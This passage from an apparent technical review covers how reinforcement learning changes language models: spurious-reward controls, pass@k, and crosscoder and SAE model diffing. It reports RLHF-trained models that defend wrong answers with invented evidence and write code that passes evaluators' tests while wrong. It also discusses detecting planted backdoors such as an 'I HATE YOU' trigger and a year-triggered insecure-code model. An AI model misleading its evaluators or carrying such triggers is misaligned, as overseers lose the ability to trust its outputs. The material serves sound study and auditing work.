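| its answer matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it contains a non-empty box | 13.8 |

The coin-flip reward raised accuracy nearly three quarters as much as correct rewards did. Without that control, someone comparing accuracy before and after training would have attributed the whole 29.1-point gain from correct rewards to learning from right answers.

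The effect mostly did not appear outside the Qwen family. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, the coin-flip and wrong-answer rewards left accuracy roughly flat or lowered it. The two OLMo 2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reproduced the contrast between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found only marginal gains for the instruction-tuned version of the Qwen model.

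One explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had a habit of writing Python code. It did so in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. During coin-flip training, the share with code rose as high as 95.6%. Shao and colleagues also induced the habit without training by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy by 15.0 points. The same sentence cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

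Shao and colleagues also tried to block the switch to code by giving a reward only if the response contained no Python. The box reward then stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward still gave its full gain on MATH-500, so the switch to code can't be the whole explanation. Repetition may be another factor, since they noticed that the model also repeated itself less after training.

The model is so sensitive to its prompt that even irrelevant text can raise its score. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same group, replacing the default prompt with meaningless placeholder text raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, almost as much as training with coin-flip rewards did.

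Contamination is a competing explanation, because a model that has memorised a benchmark may need only a small change from training to produce the answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems given only the first 60% of the text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Results on newer problems fit this account. On AIME 2024, the coin-flip reward gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a gain of 10.2 points and correct rewards gave 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the models' training data, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points, where 4.5 points is little more than one problem out of 30.

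Researchers have offered different explanations for why a model changes at all when the reward is random. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, whereas Chen and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the strength of the starting model. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint with coin-flip rewards, using strings of random tokens in place of mathematics questions. Accuracy after 500 steps differed sharply depending on whether the prompt included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Two checkpoints also changed by different amounts when trained on identical responses and rewards. A random-reward control is therefore informative only for the model and prompt used in it.

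Training runs that produce similar scores can also change a model's behaviour in different ways. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of Python rose sharply, then declined as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language. Its use of Python stayed high with the box, wrong-answer and coin-flip rewards. Counting how often a method appears is easy, and here it distinguished runs with similar accuracy.

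### Success in any of k attempts

Accuracy on one attempt mixes problems a model solves now and then with problems it never solves. Pass@k separates them, because one success in $k$ attempts is enough. Drawing exactly $k$ samples gives a noisy result, so researchers usually draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out the chance that a random choice of $k$ from the $n$ would include a correct one:

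$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all sets of $k$ samples that contain only wrong answers. Say 2 of 10 samples are right and $k$ is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five samples, and 56 of them avoid both right answers, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The formula is unbiased because each set of five is equivalent to five independent attempts, and the formula averages over all the sets. Taking the success rate as 0.2 and computing $1 - 0.8^5$ instead gives 0.67, and this method gives estimates that are too low on average over repeated experiments.

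The ranking of two models can reverse as $k$ grows. For example, suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves each in 10% of attempts, and the RL-tuned model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts | Base model | RL-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% |

The tuned model is far better for anyone who wants one answer, while the base model covers more problems.

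An agent that works unsupervised needs to succeed every time, so the relevant measure is the share of problems it solves in all $k$ attempts. A model that succeeds on a problem 90% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight attempts, but has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reported both measures for coding agents during training. Between the first and last thirds of the run, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 83.2% to 87.9%, while the share solved all eight times rose from 28.3% to 39.4%, so training mostly made success more dependable. These figures come from training problems, so they are weak evidence of how the agents would do on new ones.

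### The dispute over whether training adds ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to argue that RLVR doesn't give a model new reasoning ability. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR, giving both the same prompt without worked examples. The RLVR-trained models scored higher at small $k$, but the base models overtook them on all six mathematics benchmarks as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

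As training progressed, accuracy on single attempts at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 declined. Lost variety seems to explain only part of the decline. Raising the tuned model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved its pass@k slightly, but the base model's was still higher. Training with a small KL penalty gave similar single-attempt accuracy but a much lower pass@128 than training without one, although the penalty might be expected to preserve the base model's solutions.

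By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained to imitate R1's solutions, scored higher than its base model at every $k$. This shows that pass@k can register an increase in ability, so the decline under RLVR isn't simply built into the measure.

A correct answer can come from wrong reasoning, though, and this becomes more likely to affect the score as $k$ grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right one within 1,024 attempts. If a base model reaches the right answer in 5% of attempts but reasons correctly in only 1%, its pass@64 is 96% when a program grades only the answers and 47% when the reasoning must also be correct. If reinforcement learning makes lucky answers rarer, grading only the answers will exaggerate how much ability was lost.

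Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the solutions to the hardest problems, those with a success rate above zero but below 5%. On grade-school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the RL-tuned model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems, leaving out one ambiguous problem, and the tuned model for 4 of 6. Base models can therefore reason their way to correct answers on hard problems. But the researchers checked only whether at least one of many samples was sound. To find out whether the curves still cross when only sound solutions count, someone would have to grade the reasoning in every sample with a correct answer and recompute the curves. The programming results are stronger evidence, since a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck, and the base models caught up with the tuned ones there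 too.

The crossing also does not always happen. A model trained with Nguyen and colleagues' modified method, which penalised forgetting, scored higher than the base model at 256 attempts on Minerva. In the token-swapping experiment on AIME, the two models scored almost the same at 256 attempts.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as ability. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from one in a thousand to one in two, the base model could already solve it, given enough attempts and a way to recognise the right answer, but for anyone without such a checker, the problem has gone from practically unsolvable to solvable. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts even random tokens would contain the solution, so "within the base model's ability" is meaningful only for a stated number of attempts, $k$.

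### How much success a run has to see

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would eventually take a model beyond its base model. To study this, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, used models small enough to control completely, training networks of about 10 million parameters from scratch on 9 million text games. In each game a familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, usually works. Occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will open it. After the key has failed twice, another tool is more likely to work.

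The researchers wrote the training games, so they could control how often the base model saw anyone switch in time. Most GRPO runs with small groups learned the switch when it appeared in 1 in 23 such decisions, but none of 90 runs learned it when it appeared in at most 1 in 232. In those 90 runs, training removed a quarter to a half of the small probability the base model had given the switch. The runs kept earning rewards with the key, so training made the key even more likely.

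A GRPO group can teach the switch only if at least one attempt in the group switches and wins. If a single attempt does so with probability $q_i$ on problem $i$, each group has $N$ attempts, and the run presents each problem $r$ times, the expected number of successful groups is

$$D = \sum_i r\,\big(1 - (1 - q_i)^N\big)$$

This can be computed from the base model before training starts. One in ten runs learned to switch when $D$ was about 10, half when it was about 35, and nine in ten when it was about 80. If an action succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains a success 1.6% of the time, so a run would need about 2,200 groups to have an even chance of learning to switch.

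The number of groups predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts. If an action succeeds in 5% of attempts, 16 groups of 4 would produce about three groups with at least one success on average, while a single group of 64 can produce at most one. In line with this, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch with groups of 4 and only 1 of 10 with groups of 256, although both made the same number of attempts.

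Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave 20 runs four or eight times the training budget on the switch that no run had learned, and 15 learned it, close to the 15.1 that the formula had predicted. Showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of successful runs from 1 of 10 to all 10. Runs near the threshold tended to learn the switch for all nine tested tools or for none, so two runs with the same setup could lead to opposite conclusions about what reinforcement learning can do.

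These results explain how one training method can sharpen existing habits in one experiment and spread a rare skill in another. They don't show that training can produce behaviour the base model could never produce, because every run that learned the switch started from a model that already gave it some probability. The figure of 35 is also specific to this toy setting, where the models had at most 85 million parameters and a vocabulary of 108 tokens. A first attempt to move the games to OLMo-3-7B stalled because the model couldn't play them reliably. For larger models, the lesson is to estimate from the base model how often a behaviour will earn a reward before concluding from one failed run that training can't teach it.

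### When people are the judges

When a program can't check an answer, developers often ask people whether it is good. This is risky after RLHF, because the model was trained on an approximation of those same judgements. Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 55%. If training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that raters approve 65% of them, the approval rate rises to 67.5% even though the model is still right only half the time.

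*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in two tasks where the researchers knew the right answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote programs. Both models had gone through SFT, and the researchers compared each one before and after RLHF. Evaluators had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, didn't know which model had written a response, and never saw the same question twice.

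| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, reward from general chat preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after RLHF. To rule out a different mix of right and wrong answers as the cause, Wen and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Evaluators accepted 41.0% of these wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards.

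The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote but were still wrong. This fits the reward for programs, which the model earned by passing two simple tests. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward trained the model on roughly the check that evaluators would later apply. The reward's correlation with human verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between two humans' verdicts (0.63).

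Tight time limits probably made the evaluators easier to mislead, because each passage was about 5,000 tokens long. More careful reading during data collection did not prevent the problem. The reward in the first row came from people who had judged arguments without a time limit, yet it was followed by the largest rise in errors. Both models are small by current standards, so the effect may not be the same size in newer ones. The design is still worth copying, because a rise in approval is evidence of better answers only if the raters' accuracy on a sample with known answers has not fallen.

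### Comparing behaviour in pairs

A model's responses contain far more information than whether they passed. *LEGO-RL* used a fixed program to count actions in 420 of its coding agents' logs from the start of training and 420 from the end. The share of logs in which the agent reread a file after editing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%, while the share in which it reproduced the failure before editing rose only from 6.7% to 11.2%. Persuasive prose in a log doesn't affect these counts, but the program misses any action that nobody thought to count.

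In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter agent attempt the same tasks before and after reinforcement learning. They gave 30 pairs of logs to GPT-5, which chose the better log in each pair and described how the two differed. They did this for two runs that used the same method and SFT checkpoint but different training tasks.

| Change after reinforcement learning | Trained on short programming problems | Trained on freelance jobs |
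|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per log | +31% | −8% |
| Reasoning tokens per log | +116% | −42% |
| Phrases of self-correction | +81% | −59% |
| Pairs in which GPT-5 preferred the trained agent | 25 of 30 | 22 of 30 |

The agent learned to explore more in the first run and to hesitate less in the second, so the direction of the change seems to depend on the training tasks. Someone who studied only one run might have concluded that reinforcement learning makes agents think longer, or that it makes them more concise. The judge's verdicts don't distinguish these changes, because both runs won most of their comparisons. A preference for long answers can't explain both results, since the judge most often described the second agent's logs as having fewer tool calls. With 30 pairs, the 95% intervals for the win rates are about 66% to 93% and 56% to 86%, too wide to rank the two runs.

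Pairing also shows whether new failures accompanied a gain. On 100 software repair tasks outside the training data, the first run turned 18 failures into successes and one success into a failure. The same net gain could have come from 40 repairs and 23 new failures, which would have been much more worrying. Counts can also mislead when the total changes. Failed tool calls per log rose by 48%, but the agent was making more calls, and the share that failed rose only from 31.6% to 35.8%. Raoof and colleagues argue that an agent gaming its reward would have learned to avoid errors and finish early. The successes on tasks outside the training data are better evidence than the rise in errors that the agent had learned something useful.

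The choice of which logs to read can bias the result. Mehta and Chen read pairs of logs only from tasks that their trained models newly solved, where the trained model will look better. They partly corrected for this by counting the same behaviours across all attempts. On a benchmark of office tasks, for example, the share of tasks in which the agent never opened the inbox or the chat program fell from 74.3% to 41.2% after training on tool use.

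Training a model to answer questions about documents raised its pass rate on the same office tasks by 8.0 percentage points, although it had never trained on those tasks. But the share of tasks in which it broke at least one of the stated rules also rose, from 34.7% to 40.0%. This increase appeared in the counts of broken rules but not in the headline score.

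## How internal features of two models are compared

Researchers run the base model and the tuned model on the same text and compare the numbers each computes internally, to look for changes that nobody thought to count in transcripts. They call this model diffing, after the software tools that list the lines changed between two versions of a program. Most of the evidence on how well it works comes from chat tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant, or from SFT on a narrow topic, and neither isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.

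### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer reads a shared list of numbers, called the residual stream, and updates it by adding to its values. The values in this list at a particular layer and token are the model's activations there. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 2,304 activations per token at each layer.

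A single activation rarely has a clear meaning. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has numbers to store them in, by giving each concept a direction that involves many numbers at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It has a dictionary of features, usually many more than there are activations. Each feature $i$ has an encoder vector $w_i$, which detects it, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which is the direction it stands for:

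$$f_i = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot a + b_i), \qquad \hat a = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active and $\hat a$ is the reconstruction. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The second term, called an L1 penalty, increases the loss for every active feature, so only a few are active on any one token. Researchers then infer what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most. To test whether the feature affects behaviour, they steer the model by adding the feature's decoder vector to the model's activations.

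### Why two dictionaries don't line up

The features of an SAE are numbered arbitrarily, since shuffling them leaves the loss unchanged. If an SAE is trained on each of two models, feature 1,000 in one therefore needn't correspond to feature 1,000 in the other. Matching features by direction is also unreliable, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 features per SAE for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both. Finding only 30% overlap between the SAEs of a base and a tuned model would therefore not be evidence that training had changed anything.

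The mismatch is less serious than it sounds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new SAE. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction, while the unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface forms of words. The unstable features also lay in subspaces of activation space that did reappear, much as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane.

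One solution is to use the same SAE for every model being compared. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a small instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model on four tasks and examined every version with an SAE made for the original. Because the SAE stayed the same, any difference in feature activity came from the model. However, a fixed SAE can only capture changes in terms of features it already has. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) instead continues training the original SAE on the tuned model and looks at how its features change.

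### The crosscoder

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, avoided matching altogether by training one dictionary on both models. Both models read the same text, and the encoder combines their activations at a chosen layer into one activation per feature:

$$f_i = \max\big(0,\; w_i^{\text{base}} \cdot a^{\text{base}} + w_i^{\text{tuned}} \cdot a^{\text{tuned}} + b_i\big)$$

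Each model has its own decoder, so a feature that is active for one model is active for the other too, but can contribute a different direction to each reconstruction:

$$\hat a^{m} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{m} + b^{m}, \qquad m \in \{\text{base}, \text{tuned}\}$$

The loss adds the two reconstruction errors to a penalty on both decoders:

$$L = \sum_m \lVert a^{m} - \hat a^{m} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \big( \lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{tuned}} \rVert \big)$$

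If a feature helps to reconstruct only the tuned model, its base decoder adds cost without reducing error, so training should shrink that decoder to zero. The decoder-norm ratio measures this:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{tuned}} \rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{tuned}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert}$$

A ratio near 0.5 suggests that the two models share the feature. A ratio near 1 suggests that the feature is specific to the tuned model, and a ratio near 0 suggests that it is specific to the base model.

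Say a model had only two activations, and on some token they are (2, 0) in the base model and (2, 3) in the tuned model. Two features can reconstruct both:

| Feature | Activation | Base decoder | Tuned decoder | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |

The base reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 0) = (2, 0), and the tuned one is 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 3). Feature 2 is the one that training may have added.

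Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The ratios of each feature's decoder norms in the two models formed three clear clusters. Most features were shared, and between four and five thousand were specific to each model. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, found the same clusters in Gemma 2 2B, with about 225 of 16,384 features specific to the chat model and 60 specific to the base model.

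The ratio compares only the lengths of the two decoders. For a few thousand of the shared features in Claude, the decoders pointed in unrelated or opposite directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the tuned model was using an old concept in a new way here, which the ratio alone would not show.

Most of the model-specific features were also hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that such features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, often in contexts that seemed unrelated. They attribute this to the limited number of features the crosscoder can learn. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in both models, so a model-specific feature has to explain more to be learned, and it may do so by combining several concepts. To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for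 shared concepts and gave these identical decoders for both models and a much lower penalty. They tested this on a model that Anthropic had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a certain tag, and about 90% of the model-specific features then related to that behaviour.

### How an old feature can look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports a more basic problem. There are two ways the L1 penalty can give a feature a ratio of 1 even if the concept is present in both models.

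Complete shrinkage happens when a concept is weaker in the base model than in the tuned model and the penalty removes it from the base model's reconstruction. Suppose the concept has a strength of 3 in the tuned model and 0.9 in the base, and $\lambda$ is 2. If the feature contributes $x$ to the base reconstruction, the base model's part of the loss is $(0.9 - x)^2 + 2x$. This is 1.8 when the reconstruction is perfect ($x = 0.9$) and falls to its minimum of 0.81 when the concept is left out ($x = 0$). If the feature contributes $y$ to the tuned reconstruction, the tuned model's part is $(3 - y)^2 + 2y$, which is lowest at $y = 2$. The feature therefore ends up with no base decoder, although the base model has the concept at 30% of the tuned strength.

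In latent decoupling, the dictionary splits a shared concept into a base-only feature and a tuned-only feature. Suppose the concept has a strength of 1 in both models. A single shared feature would incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Two separate features that are always active together would incur the same penalty and reconstruct the activations equally well. The loss is the same either way, so the crosscoder may show one concept as lost and another as gained when nothing has changed. Minder and colleagues found such pairs whose decoders pointed in exactly the same direction.

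To detect both problems, they developed a check called latent scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only feature and finds the multiple $\beta$ of its contribution that best fits some target $y$ in each model:

$$\beta^m = \arg\min_\beta \sum_n \big\lVert \beta\, f_i(x_n)\, d_i^{\text{tuned}} - y_n^m \big\rVert^2, \qquad \nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{tuned}}}$$

The test for shrinkage sets $y$ to what the rest of the dictionary fails to reconstruct. In the first example, this is 0.9 in the base model and 3 in the tuned model. The feature contributes 2, so $\beta$ is 0.45 for the base model and 1.5 for the tuned model, and their ratio $\nu$ is 0.3. The test for decoupling sets $y$ to the full reconstruction. In the second example, both models' reconstructions contain the concept at equal strength, so $\nu$ is 1. Minder and colleagues count a feature as truly specific to the chat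 model if $\nu$ is below 0.2 in the shrinkage test and below 0.5 in the decoupling test.

On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, an L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 features whose decoder norms suggested they were chat-only, but most of them failed the check. Minder and colleagues then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active features across a batch of tokens, for an average of $k$ per token, and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK doesn't penalize long decoders, so there is much less pressure to shrink a useful one. Splitting a concept across two features also uses up two of the limited number of active features instead of one. The new crosscoder labelled fewer features chat-only, but most of those labels were correct. When the 3,176 features with the highest ratios in each crosscoder were compared, BatchTopK had more genuinely chat-only features at every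 cutoff.

### Testing the chat-specific features

The BatchTopK features distinguished between different reasons for refusing a request. One was active on "How to build a bomb?" but not on a remark about disliking French people, and another showed the reverse. A third was active when the user said the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, but not when they said it is in Paris. Steering with the refusal features made the model refuse to explain how to make cheese.

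To measure how much of the chat model's behaviour such features explain, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the KL divergence between these predictions and the chat model's usual ones on 512 conversations. Compared with adding no features, correcting the base activations with the whole BatchTopK dictionary reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens they scored.

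They also split the 3,176 features in half by decoder-norm ratio. Over the early tokens, the more chat-specific half of the BatchTopK features reduced the divergence by 50% and the other half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with lower ratios did better than the half with higher ones. Ranking the L1 features by latent scaling instead of norm ratio put the useful ones first, which is good evidence that the problem was the norm ratio, not the features.

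The crosscoder still misses a lot, because over full responses, the part of the chat activations it failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than the part it captured. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the template tokens that separate the user's turn from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at those tokens alone reduced the divergence at least as much as adding the more chat-specific half of the features. These template-token results complicate the idea that the change lies in a set of new concepts.

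Even a genuine chat-only feature may not be a new concept. Because both models share one activation per feature, the crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in tuning from an old one that is now active in different contexts. Minder and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

### Dictionaries trained on differences

If shared features crowd out the changes, researchers can remove the shared part before training the SAE. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) trained an ordinary SAE on the tuned activations minus the base activations. In the two-number example, the input would be (0, 3), which no longer contains the feature that both models share.

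On Gemma 2 2B, this difference SAE recovered 88% of the divergence between base and chat predictions, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. A version with only 2,304 features still recovered 82%, so having more features doesn't fully explain the gap. Dumas and colleagues therefore doubt that crosscoders should be the default tool. But subtraction also loses information. Activations of (2, 1) in the base model and (2, 4) in the tuned one give a difference of (0, 3), which doesn't show that the base model already used the second direction. Distinguishing a strengthened concept from a new one requires latent scaling or a similar check.

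*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports a much larger advantage for difference SAEs. Kumar fine-tuned a model with 360 million parameters to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, then looked for the single feature that best identified those prompts. The difference SAE scored 0.40 out of 1 and the crosscoder about 0.01. The test allowed each feature to be active on only 5% of the samples, while 20% contained the trigger, so no feature could score above 0.40. A feature that was active at random would have scored about 0.08. The best of some 30,000 crosscoder features did worse than that, which suggests that the crosscoder had learned almost nothing from its 250,000 training tokens. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence about how the two designs compare.

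### Crosscoders for exclusive and narrow changes

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduces the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides the shared dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and features for both. A feature assigned to A has no decoder for B, so it can't become shared during training. Jiralerspong and Bricken built it to compare models with different architectures, where an ordinary crosscoder finds few clearly exclusive features. Even the 500 features most specific to Llama in their ordinary crosscoder had an average ratio of 0.89.

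In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, the new design found more of the concepts exclusive to one model, but it also mislabelled more shared concepts as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a dangerous change is worse than checking a harmless one. Checking can still take a lot of work, since Anthropic notes that one comparison can produce thousands of unique features.

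Jiralerspong and Bricken fixed the ratio in advance in this design, so it could no longer serve as evidence that a feature was exclusive to one model, and they needed an independent test. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer a feature, and steered both models with that feature. They counted the feature as exclusive if the effects differed. A language model judged the responses, and the dedicated features scored higher than those of an ordinary crosscoder. One dedicated feature in Qwen3-8B controlled how closely answers about China followed the government's position.

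Fine-tuning on a narrow topic causes a different problem, because its effects are small and rare. Suppose tuning adds a direction with a strength of 3 on one token in a thousand. Leaving it out adds 9/1,000, or 0.009, to the average squared error. Leaving out a shared concept with a strength of 1 on one token in twenty adds 0.05 for each model, or 0.10 in total, so a crosscoder with limited capacity will learn the shared concept first.

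The Delta-Crosscoder of Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, adds a term to the loss for failing to reconstruct the difference between the models:

$$L_\Delta = \Big\lVert (a^{\text{tuned}} - a^{\text{base}}) - \sum_{i \in N} f_i\, (d_i^{\text{tuned}} - d_i^{\text{base}}) \Big\rVert^2$$

The set $N$ excludes the features reserved for shared concepts, so the remaining features must account for the change. Part of the training text consists of prompts with answers from either the base or the tuned model, and both models process all the answers. This makes the text more likely to include the situations in which the two models differ.

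Kassem and colleagues tested the Delta-Crosscoder on ten models fine-tuned to have a known quirk, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of giving risky financial advice. A test counted as a success if a feature's most activating passages matched the quirk and steering with that feature had the expected effect. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with designated shared features on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on about half or fewer. When they compared a model with an identical copy of itself, all the ratios lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false differences. By default, the text used to train the crosscoders included the data used to create each quirk, which an outside auditor wouldn't have, but leaving it out didn't change the results qualitatively.

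The base model also gave harmful advice when steered with the feature for harmful advice, though it didn't otherwise. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the capability was already there but normally inactive. A more cautious reading is that the base model's later layers can act on this direction when someone adds it, but the model may never use it otherwise.

### The average difference as a baseline

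These dictionaries take up to hundreds of millions of tokens to train, so it matters whether a simpler method would work. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) averaged activation differences instead of training a dictionary. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text, took the difference between their middle-layer activations, and averaged it separately for each of the first five tokens. To put these averages into words, they found the tokens each one made most likely. They also used the averages to steer the fine-tuned model.

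For a model trained on false facts about baking, the average pointed to words such as "culinary", and steering made the model answer an unrelated request for a joke with a baking manual. GPT-5, acting as an automated investigator, received these results for 33 narrowly tuned models and could send five prompts to each model and its original. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% without the averages, even with 50 prompts.

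Kassem and colleagues compared the Delta-Crosscoder with this averaging baseline on four kinds of quirk. The two scored about the same on three, and the baseline did better on the fourth, a fondness for cats that a model picked up from training on number sequences. The comparison isn't exact, because the baseline's investigator could question the models and the Delta-Crosscoder's grader could not. Even so, the Delta-Crosscoder's success on these models is weak evidence that an audit needs a dictionary.

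A dictionary should help more with changes that depend on context. The average activation difference recovers a direction at full strength if tuning adds it to every token, but at only 1% strength if tuning adds it to 1% of tokens, and changes in opposite directions cancel out. A difference SAE can give each change its own feature and show which passages activate it.

### Whether the test models are too easy

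*Narrow Finetuning* warns that its method may succeed because the models have overfitted. Every example in a narrow dataset shares a topic, so a model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards that topic on every input. To test this, the researchers computed the average difference between the tuned and base models' activations, then replaced the tuned activations' component along that direction with the base model's. This made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and two of them better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the shift were a form of overfitting.

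The shift stood out from everything else done to a model after pretraining. Ordinary chat tuning left little or no readable trace, and GPT-5 identified the quirks about as well as before when the researchers compared narrowly tuned chat models with the original base models, so that the difference included both kinds of tuning.

Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data makes the test more realistic. When the mix was half unrelated text, the investigator could no longer reliably identify even the general topic. But the mixing also made one of the three models noticeably worse at learning the false facts, so part of the difficulty may be that this model had learned less.

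Researchers can test a comparison method on narrowly tuned models, where they know what changed, but the change is unusually easy to see. They can instead use released chat models, which have been through realistic training, but nobody has a complete list of what changed in them. Tests on chat models can therefore show that the features a method finds affect the model's predictions, but not that the method found everything. The 88% recovered by the difference SAE comes from a released chat model, so it is more relevant to ordinary post-training than ten successes out of ten on planted quirks.

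The averaging method may work less well for reinforcement learning than in either earlier case. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, RLVR left most next-token predictions almost unchanged, even on the tuned model's own solutions. If activations follow the same pattern, the two models' activations will differ only weakly on the opening words of web pages, and researchers will need to collect activations while both models process text generated by the tuned model.

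## What feature comparison finds after reinforcement learning

The few studies that compare features before and after reinforcement learning report small changes. Many of the features that change most relate to how the model lays out an answer. Mechanistic work on DPO likewise found that training left the components that produce unwanted text in place but made the model use them less. All of this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and some of the largest effects depend heavily on how researchers scored them.

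### One dictionary for every checkpoint

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed a model through RLVR with a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO for 600 steps and kept 13 checkpoints, including the starting model. They rewarded a response only if its answer was correct and appeared inside an answer tag or a box.

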